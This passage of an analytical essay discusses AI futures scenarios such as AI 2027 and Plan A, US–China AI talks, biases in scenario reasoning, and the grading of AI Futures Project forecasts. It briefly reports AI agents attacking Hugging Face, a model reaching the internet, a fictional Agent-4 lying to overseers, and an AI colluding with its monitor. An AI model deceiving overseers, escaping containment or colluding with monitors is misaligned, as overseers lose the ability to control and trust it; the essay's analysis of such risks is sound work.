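China isn't publicly calling for slower development either. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Plan A also aims to share the benefits of AI widely, but it depends on companies keeping the weights of their most powerful models secret. Both governments would therefore have to change their positions, with Washington accepting limits and Beijing accepting less openness about the models themselves.

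### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in September during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular exchange that the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that it was due to meet by November. Trump and Xi also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

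*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent's November remarks on what the United States wanted from the talks. He said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The channel would let either country quickly warn the other about a serious AI incident.

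Such a channel could be useful in several of the scenarios. If an AI system escaped from an American datacenter and attacked Chinese computers, the Chinese government might mistake the attack for an act of war. A prompt warning could prevent that. Because the channel wouldn't require either government to slow down, it is much easier to agree on than a limit on training.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Trump told reporters that both leaders saw safeguards, "at least on a minimal basis", as a good thing. Asked what that meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Veja wrote that day, two months after the Washington summit,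 that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

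If both countries kept this commitment, it would block one step in the race ending, where American commanders drop their objections to taking humans out of the loop. But in the slow branch of *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, both governments secretly break a very similar commitment. Bessent's description includes no inspections, and inspectors would find it hard to confirm that a human had really made a decision, because an officer with only seconds to approve an AI system's recommendation may do so without evaluating it.

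The leaders' good relations also haven't ended the contest over chips. In the days before the summit, Washington stepped up efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that the departments run by Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who both sat beside Trump at the meeting, had helped draft the latest restrictions. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, told NDTV that the summit wouldn't change America's basic decision to compete with China. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

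Chip restrictions could make a slowdown more or less likely. They may preserve the American lead, which would give the United States more time to spend on safety and China more reason to accept a deal. But they also give China more reason to hide its chips, and Plan A needs both countries to declare them. China could respond with its own restrictions. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. In *Intelligence Rising*, such disruptions slowed AI only somewhat and made the world less stable.

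Cooperation between the US and China on easier subjects might eventually make harder agreements possible. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said the two governments may prefer to start with agricultural trade, where they can show results and build trust. But this route is slow, and AI systems might automate AI research by the end of 2028.

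### From days to years

The table compares the main decisions of 2026 with the slowdowns in the scenarios.

| Slowdown | Who decides | Evidence | Length | Do rivals slow down too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The company | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Two weeks for some training | Anthropic paused some work that summer, but not under a joint agreement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The company | A model reached the internet | 11 days | No joint agreement |
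| US–China dialogue, from September 2026 | Both governments | Shared concern about AI incidents | No slowdown agreed | Not applicable |
| Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | A committee of officials and executives | Circumstantial signs, then proof that Agent-4 lied | About three months to build an aligned replacement | American rivals merge into OpenBrain; China keeps racing |
| *Plan A* | Both governments | Years of alarming incidents | About ten years | Yes, under mutual inspection |

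A leading developer will evidently stop training for a week or two after an obvious security failure. A pause like OpenAI's delays the company's work only briefly and stays under its control, while continuing without repairs would risk another embarrassing incident. It is reasonable to expect more such pauses. They could give staff time to make repairs and get them used to the idea that training can stop.

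A slowdown of several months would require a company to accept that a competitor might overtake it, and the company would probably need help from its government, as OpenBrain does. Nothing OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026 tested whether they would slow down for that long. Anthropic dropped its pledge, which is a reason to doubt that they would, although a pledge by one company was always going to be hardest to keep when the race was closest.

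Plan A would need still more, since two governments would have to limit their own companies and let a rival verify the limits. The announced terms of the US–China dialogue don't include training limits, chip declarations or inspections. The talks do give officials a place to raise those subjects, something the governments in *AI 2027* lack until they are close to war.

Trump's opposition matters most until his term ends in January 2029. Under Plan A, his successor would make the decision, and may see worse accidents and face different voters. But the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare, so a government that wanted the option in early 2029 would have to start by early 2028 at the latest, while Trump is still president. Paying for that work wouldn't commit him to a slowdown. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could begin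 by deciding what counts as "minimal" safeguards.

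## Does a detailed story make a risk look more likely than it is?

Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing, but can't make it more likely. According to the *conjunction rule* of probability, two things can't both happen more often than either one happens:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

A story is therefore never more probable than its least probable part. Suppose an ending depends on five conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding. Each is likely on its own, but if they are *independent*, meaning that one condition holding doesn't change the chances of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* needs at least seven things to go right.

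The conditions in a realistic story usually depend on one another, which changes the probability of the whole story. Suppose governments are competent in half of all possible worlds, and each of five conditions has a 95% chance of holding in those worlds and a 65% chance in the others. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall. If nothing else links the conditions, all five hold in about 77% of the worlds with competent governments and 12% of the others, so the whole story has a 44% chance. That chance would be 80% if the five conditions always held or failed together, and zero if no two ever failed in the same world, because five separate 20% chances of failure would then cover every world.

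Koessler and Schuett describe *cross-impact analysis*, a technique in which experts estimate how likely each event in a set is and how the events are correlated. They class scenario analysis as a way to find risks, and other techniques as ways to estimate how likely those risks are.

The conjunction rule can also make a danger look too small. A critic could split the race ending into 20 steps, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the risk is about 1%. This would ignore the links between the steps, since each may be very likely once the earlier ones have happened. It would also mistake the probability of one story for the probability of AI takeover, which is the total across all the ways takeover could happen. If 100 mutually exclusive stories all ended in takeover, and each had a 0.3% chance, the chance of takeover would be at least 30%.

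### How stories change people's estimates

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often break the conjunction rule. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

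Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked half of a group of 115 professional analysts to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension. The analysts gave the longer story more than three times the probability, presumably because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

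No analyst saw both versions, so none could notice the inconsistency. Readers of a scenario are in much the same position unless they estimate the probability of the ending before reading how it comes about.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a partial remedy. They asked people what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group a higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When people were asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 futures and count how many end in AI takeover, then how many of those involve a secret bargain between an American and a Chinese system.

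Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when no chain of causes is described. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did. Carroll attributed this to *availability*, the tendency to judge an event as likely when it comes to mind easily.

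Philip Tetlock tested whether specialists do better. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts about the possible futures of Canada and Japan, and having them consider more specific scenarios within each broad outcome. Each scenario seemed plausible when the experts considered it, so they raised its probability without lowering the others enough. As a result, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The most open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls "foxes", inflated their totals more than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea and readily dismiss stories that don't fit it.

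The same could happen to someone who reads separate, well-written stories about AI takeover, permanent dictatorship, a world war and a lasting plateau in AI progress. She might give them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 25% and 45%, which add up to 140%. If exactly one of the four outcomes must happen, and she scales her estimates down in proportion so that they total 100%, her estimate for takeover falls from 40% to about 29%.

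None of these experiments used stories about AI, so they don't show how much *AI 2027* changed anyone's estimates. There is some anecdotal evidence that readers took it as more certain than its authors did. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone there was a year left, or maybe two. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable because the group had always said it didn't know when AGI would arrive. The reader replied that he was far from the only person who attached high confidence to that year.

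Raising an estimate after reading a story can be reasonable, though. Someone who had never considered that an AI system might collude with the system monitoring it has learned about a new way for oversight to fail. It makes sense for her to raise her estimate, as long as her probabilities still add up to 100% and she doesn't rate the whole story as more likely than any of its parts.

### Two endings out of many

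A second ending may keep readers from fixating on one future. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) lists several biases that distort work with scenarios, including *anchoring*, in which people base all later estimates on the first one without rechecking it. Anchoring is more likely when planners use a single scenario. Someone who has read only the race ending might treat extinction as the normal result of building superintelligence, and the slowdown ending gives that person a reason to reconsider.

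A story with two endings can suggest that only two futures exist and that they are equally likely. A reader who knows nothing else about AI risk might put extinction at 50%. If the story had four endings and humanity died in only one, the same reader might say 25%, though neither figure would be based on evidence about AI. The close votes in *AI 2027* add to the impression of even odds. Shell's practice of writing two scenarios removed the tempting middle option, but having only two encourages people to treat them as equally likely.

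The two endings also leave out half the possible combinations of vote and outcome. Suppose the committee is equally likely to vote either way, and the chance of survival is 25% after slowing down and 5% after carrying on, as in the earlier rough estimate.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Committee slows down | 12.5% (the slowdown ending) | 37.5% (no published ending) |
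| Committee carries on | 2.5% (no published ending) | 47.5% (the race ending) |

With these invented figures, the two published endings account for 60% of the probability. The committee would be three times as likely to slow down and fail as to slow down and succeed, but *AI 2027* has no ending in which it slows down and fails. A reader who knew only the published endings could easily conclude that slowing down leads to survival.

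Other missing branches start before the vote. The memo might never leak, China might invade Taiwan in the summer, or AI progress might stall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), sorts expert opinion on AGI into three broad groups. "Scaling maximalists" expect it by the early 2030s, mainly from adding computing power to current methods. "Paradigm shift advocates" think it needs new ideas, and give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may expect capable systems soon, but think the economy will take until the 2040s or later to change much. Sarma and colleagues place *AI 2027* in the first group. Its two endings differ in a political choice, but both take that group's view of the technology.

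Larger sets of scenarios cover more of these views, but assigning probabilities to them is harder. For example, the Government Office for Science's five scenarios can overlap, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. For a branching story, the simplest improvement would be to describe each missing branch in a sentence, add one labelled "something else", and give every branch a probability.

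### Could a story about a race encourage one?

Critics of race stories also worry that the stories could encourage a race. An official who reads that China is two months behind, and that the first country to build superintelligence will control the future, may decide to speed up AI development.

Sarma and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem, which they call *reflexivity*. Forecasts of rapid progress attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic forecasts may slow it. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips improved and became a target for the industry. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up.

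Moore's law shows that a forecast can speed up a technology, but chipmakers had good reason to want that forecast to come true. In *AI 2027*, the race kills the winners too, so a leader who believed the whole story would have a strong reason to slow down. The danger is that leaders will believe the opening, with its stolen model and close Chinese rival, and dismiss the extinction as science fiction. This is a natural way to read the story because, by the conjunction rule, the opening must be at least as probable as the opening followed by either ending.

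The evidence so far doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, and the Trump administration still opposes a general slowdown, but it might well have opposed one even if he hadn't read it. Sarma and colleagues also point out that shared forecasts can help people coordinate safety research and prepare regulation. A writer who worries about encouraging a race could make the reasons for distrusting the AI system as detailed and convincing as the reasons for fearing the rival.

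### What detail is good for

A detailed story can seem far-fetched just because it includes conditions that a vague claim leaves out. "Governments will step in if AI becomes dangerous" sounds more probable than a story about a leaked memo and a divided committee. But the first claim also depends on someone noticing the danger, telling a person with the authority to act, and persuading that person in time. A scenario writer has to say how each of these things happens, and readers can then object to any of them.

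A scenario can also stand for a family of similar futures. Readers can learn from the race ending without believing that superintelligence will arrive in exactly December 2027, and the story would work much the same way with different companies and dates. The AI Futures Project says that Agent-5's persuasiveness hardly matters to the plot, but that Agent-4's unreadable reasoning matters a great deal. One way to test a detail is to change it and see whether the ending still follows. The family of futures that share the important details is more likely than the exact story, but all of those details still have to hold.

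A story can also help test a policy, even if nobody estimates how likely the story is. In *scenario scrutiny*, someone who proposes a policy writes out in detail how events would go if people adopted it. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* claims that many proposals for managing AGI fail this test, because it is hard to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. The writer can then use the problems they run into to improve the proposal.

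*AI 2040: Plan A* describes what would happen if the deal collapsed, and this detail allowed critics to notice that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes. That is a flaw whether the plan's chance of adoption is 5% or 20%. A one-line call for "international cooperation on AI" would have been too vague for critics to find such a flaw.

Among other checks, the AI Futures Project asks whether the people in the story act according to their incentives. A reader objected that this makes little sense for leaders like Trump, who may act more on ego or whim than on national interest. A member of the group replied that a plan is less credible, but not ruled out, if it works only when a major actor behaves very differently from its incentives. The plan's author can still argue that the actor probably will behave that way.

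Another reader thought that scenarios rest on unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide, who can overrule them, and who will obey without enforcement. If nobody has the legitimate power to order a pause, a story in which a pause works doesn't test the policy. This is a fair objection to many scenarios, but it can be met with more scrutiny, by requiring writers to name the person who gives each order and explain why others comply.

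Scenario scrutiny tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works. If even the policy's supporters can't write one, the policy probably has a serious problem. But a skilled writer can find a plausible-looking path for almost any policy, so a success story is only weak evidence that the policy would work. Choosing between two policies that both pass also requires some idea of how often each would work.

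*Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, suggests comparing strategies across several plausible futures, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which includes human extinction.) The comparison helps identify a policy that does well in every future. If a policy does better in some futures and worse in others, the choice still depends on how likely those futures are. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wants governments to combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

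### Separating the writers from the estimators

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group imagine new catastrophes and another estimate how likely they are and how much damage they would do. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Analysts who rely on past disasters will miss the last two kinds.

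The model for this is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks for their likely losses. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The description gives the wind direction and the neighborhoods affected, so insurers can work out which customers would make claims.

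Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a repeated process for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe.
2. *Underwriters*, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency combines these estimates with those for disasters that have already happened, and publishes the story and the numbers.
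4. The agency writes another account, and the process repeats.

The basic calculation multiplies an event's expected frequency, $\lambda$, by its average loss, $\xi$. An event with a 1% chance each year and an average loss of $10 billion has an expected loss of about $100 million a year. Now suppose an analyst who doesn't use scenarios has only a probability $\pi$ of noticing this risk. On average, her estimate is lower than the underwriters' by

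$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

If she has a 20% chance of noticing it, the shortfall is $80 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result for many risks at once.

However, the result measures her error against the underwriters' estimate, which could be wrong. Suppose the true chance was only 0.1% a year. The true expected loss would be $10 million, and the underwriters' estimate would still be $100 million. Her estimate would average $20 million, which is closer to the truth even though she ignored most of the scenarios.

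Carpenter and colleagues call this danger "hyperanxiety" and argue that underwriters who didn't write the story can approach it skeptically and give it a low probability. In their model, this improves the estimate if the underwriters' errors shrink fast enough as the imagined disaster gets bigger, but they assume that pattern and don't test it. Tversky and Kahneman's results give some reason for doubt, because the analysts at the 1982 conference were professionals judging a story someone else had written, and they still gave the longer version a higher probability. Showing some underwriters only the outcome and others the whole story would test whether the details influence their estimates.

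The terrorism exercise doesn't resolve this doubt either, because its insurers mainly estimate losses. Estimating the damage from a bomb of known size is much easier than estimating how often someone will set one off. The model fits human extinction even less well, because it treats catastrophes as events that can recur and have a finite average loss. The method seems better suited to smaller disasters, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or Carpenter and colleagues' example of a nerve-agent attack on the New York subway.

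Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include a pivotal event at which a different action would have prevented the loss, which could be especially useful for branching scenarios. In the subway example, security agencies might monitor requests to AI systems for help making toxic chemicals, then check the laboratories that stock the ingredients. Underwriters could estimate the expected loss with and without this step, and the difference would be an estimate of how much the step reduces the loss.

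Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The writers may keep imagining familiar disasters, or prefer dramatic ones. The model treats disasters as separate, although one may set off another. Publishing the stories could also help criminals, or let a misaligned AI system learn which attacks people are ready for. Max Harms made a similar point when he predicted that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*. Keeping some stories secret would reduce these risks but prevent outsiders from checking those stories.

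*Dark Speculation* presents a procedure and a mathematical model, but no trial showing that the procedure produces accurate estimates. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the procedure is useful is to try it.

### Using forecasts to choose scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, and advise against building a plan around one predicted date. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. Governments could prepare for the early arrival of AGI in the same way.

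They also want forecasters to ask how AI would develop with and without a particular policy. Governments should decide in advance which developments would lead them to revise their plans, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

The review gives reasons to be cautious about the numbers too. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2047, but their median for the full automation of labor was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is the time it takes to put a technology to use. But Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. In a forecasting tournament, skilled forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. So a probability given without a story also depends on how someone asks for it, and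 adding a probability to a story doesn't make the story reliable.

Sarma and colleagues describe their work as a synthesis of existing research rather than a systematic review. AI models wrote most of the text, directed by the researchers, who checked the sources and corrected mistakes, including references to papers that didn't exist. The researchers did not test whether officials make better decisions when they combine forecasts with scenarios, so the recommendation to do so is a reasonable judgment about planning rather than an experimental result.

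Sarma and colleagues also notice that some harms are harder to picture than others. If dangerous AI arrives and nobody has prepared, the harm will be vivid and people will know whom to blame, whereas the harm from governments restricting AI too much will be spread out and mostly invisible, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Someone who compares only vivid disasters could justify almost any precaution. Scenario writers could partly correct for this by describing an unnecessary slowdown in as much detail as a fatal race, including the patients who die waiting for a treatment and the small companies that can't afford to comply with the rules.

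## How well have the scenarios matched events so far?

A grader scores a scenario by comparing its dated claims with what happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo also use this comparison to correct *AI 2027*. If events are roughly following the scenario, they estimate how fast events are moving relative to it and adjust its later dates to match.

They call this speed the *pace of progress*. If a company's revenue takes six months to reach some level in the story and eight months in reality, the pace is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. A later event then falls at

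$$\text{new date} = \text{start} + \frac{\text{date in the story} - \text{start}}{\text{pace}}$$

The story starts in April 2025 and, by the AI Futures Project's count, reaches full automation of coding 21 months later, at the start of 2027. At 75% of that pace, full automation would take 28 months and arrive in the summer of 2027.

Descriptions are harder to score than numbers, because a grader who already knows what happened can choose a generous reading. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began calling itself "MechaHitler". Lifland and Kokotajlo list this as a possible counterexample. However, a note to the story had limited the claim to unprovoked incidents, and they are unsure how much users provoked this one. A correct claim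 also deserves little credit if everyone expected it. Lifland and Kokotajlo say this about their description of how companies train models, which was already true when they published it.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

The AI Futures Project says that *What 2026 looks like* got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. It says the story correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, training runs costing $100 million, sweeping controls on chip exports, and *inference scaling*, which means using more computing power per answer to get better answers. Kokotajlo wrote the story more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that a reader who missed the date could take the post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that he was wrong about AI propaganda, which has been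 less effective than he feared.

These verdicts come from Kokotajlo's own group and from a co-author of his next scenario. An outside account, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), also credits him with foreseeing the boom in chatbots and inference scaling, but doesn't weigh his correct predictions against his wrong ones. The record is also subject to a selection effect, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers remember Kokotajlo's post partly because it did well. The post is good evidence that he understood where the technology was heading, but much weaker evidence about how governments or misaligned systems would behave, because its story stopped before either question became urgent.

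### The grades for AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although they think no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

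The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figure because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power can achieve than how much of it companies will have. That is a reasonable argument, but someone who preferred the other method could have reported 84%.

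The grade for progress on time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. For coding tasks at 80% success, progress was running at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's original model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph the group first published, which contained an error.

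The group raised its overall estimate to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. Part of the rise may come from a change in which predictions it counted. In August it dropped the old ones about mid-2025 benchmarks, where it had done badly, and about computing power in late 2025, where it had mostly done well.

The largest error in the August grading was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the group had chosen. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader trusted the survey over the forecasters' impression that attention had grown, reasoning that forecasters mostly hear from people who already care about AI. In reply, someone suggested leaving the measure out, since AI doesn't improve faster when the public notices it. Leaving it out makes sense for predicting dates, but the measure matters a good deal for the endings, because public pressure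 is one reason the committee votes to slow down.

All these grades are self-assessments. The group deserves credit for publishing its misses, but it chose the measures, interpreted the vague passages and decided how to average. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a wider group of forecasters, though the AI Futures Project helped write it. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, those forecasters, like the group, overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score for the end of 2025 (88%, against an actual 81%) and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

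FutureSearch, a forecasting company, co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*. From the start, it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its partners predicted, partly because companies might put commercial success ahead of the race to AGI.

### The story's claims for 2026

In the story, OpenBrain's revenue for 2026 is $35 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo also put its annualized revenue, or run rate, at $55 billion by the end of the year. A run rate is what a company would earn in a year if it kept earning at its current rate, so a fast-growing company's run rate in December is well above its revenue for the year. The two figures are consistent, because a company whose run rate grew by a constant percentage each month, from $20 billion to $55 billion over a year, would take in about $35 billion.

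Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the source is right, a leading developer passed the year-end figure five months early.

Spending is harder to compare. *AI 2027* puts the AI computing equipment in use worldwide in 2026 at $1 trillion, a total built up over several years. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) covers one year of planned investment by four companies, some of it for purposes other than AI. The same companies invested about $410 billion the year before. The figure in *AI 2027* so far looks about the right size, but this comparison can't show whether it is 20% too high or too low.

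The speed-up of research matters most to the plot and is the hardest to measure. OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 by the end of the year. Most real estimates cover only part of research:

- A study by METR found that AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.
- Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding four times as fast, on average. Kokotajlo suspects that they overestimate, and his own figure for August is 2.
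- Greenblatt privately estimated that AI multiplied the labor that goes into AI research by 1.7.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, he calculates, a researcher's output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree.

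The multiplier in the story also accounts for time spent waiting for experiments, which faster coding doesn't shorten. As Lifland and Kokotajlo point out, doubling the speed of coding speeds up research as a whole by much less. The real multiplier was probably still below the story's, but nobody has measured it directly.

| Claim for 2026 | In *AI 2027* | Record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer's revenue for the whole year | $35 billion | Not known until the year ends |
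| Leading developer's run rate at year-end | $55 billion | Anthropic above $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters |
| Spending | $1 trillion of AI computing equipment in use worldwide | $725 billion of planned investment by four companies, not all for AI |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research | 1.5 times early in the year, 1.9 times by the end | Probably lower; estimates for coding alone run from 1.04 to 4 times |
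| China's lag | About six months | Four to seven months |

Both figures for China come from versions of the August update, which compare American and Chinese models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The version on the group's blog puts the gap at about seven months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts it at about four and adds that the index may understate it.

The political part of the China prediction failed. In the story, the Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research in mid-2026 and sends most new chips to one site. The AI Futures Project sees no sign of this, though its members say they aren't experts on China. It also marks down the claim that the leading developer would by now be secure against insiders and criminal gangs, since OpenAI and Anthropic aren't secure against their own AI agents.

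### The model behind the dates

The group published a statistical model alongside the story to estimate when companies would have a *superhuman coder*, a system that does the work of a human AI researcher 30 times as fast and at one-thirtieth of the cost. A physicist who posts as titotal examined the model's code in 2025 and argued that its structure could not support its conclusions.

One of the model's two methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success that was doubling every 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon at which a system would count as a superhuman coder, and Lifland chose ten years. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and a similar probability to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

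titotal's main objection was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

$t$ never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$, which is 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, however large $n$ gets. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon within four years, whatever the starting time horizon.

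This makes the starting data almost irrelevant. If the target is ten working years of 2,000 hours each, the superexponential curve reaches it in about 37 months from a start of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from a start of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times lower. With a constant doubling time, it would take about 73 and 234 months. When a Reddit user tried the nanosecond start in the group's own code, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026.

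titotal accepted that such a curve might work as an approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for this one in particular. The model treated the 10% as certain, and titotal argued that its curves fitted METR's past measurements poorly. Some of the supporting arguments were weak as well. The forecasters had written that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this made faster-than-exponential growth more likely. titotal pointed out that it does the opposite. If older models sat unreleased for longer, they reached their abilities earlier than their release dates suggest, so progress since then has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

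Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland promised to fix several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He denied that the critique overturned the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Both sides have a point. The curve's shape largely determined the model's result, so the model couldn't show that 2027 was likely, but that doesn't mean 2027 is wrong. Lifland himself hadn't fully trusted the model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030.

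The group's newer method depends much more on its starting data. It takes the amount by which AI speeds up coding beyond normal speed, and assumes that this extra grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 today, an extra that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20 when a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI systems, a milestone the group calls the *Automated Coder*. The wait is then

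$$5 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

from August 2026, which gives spring 2028. If the speed-up today were only 1.2, the wait would be about 33 months.

The inputs are still shaky. Evidence for the doubling time comes largely from two surveys of Anthropic staff seven months apart. The earlier one covered only heavy users of the company's coding tool and reported a median, while the later one reported a geometric mean. One reader asked how speeding up human coders could show that AI can work without them. The group replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speed-up indicates how close AI is to doing all of it.

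Kokotajlo was struck that he got similar dates by extrapolating from coding speed, revenue and time horizons. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but he chose the parameters for all three extrapolations. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admits it may still have been biased toward its existing views.

### How the forecasts moved

Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 when *AI 2027* came out to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the forecasting model. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced that model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

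Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and eWeek wrote that Kokotajlo and his collaborators were "backpedaling". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replies that the press had compared the group's old mode (the single most likely year) with its new medians. Several newspapers had also mistaken the default settings on the model's website, which reflected Lifland's views, for Kokotajlo's. The forecasts had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied.

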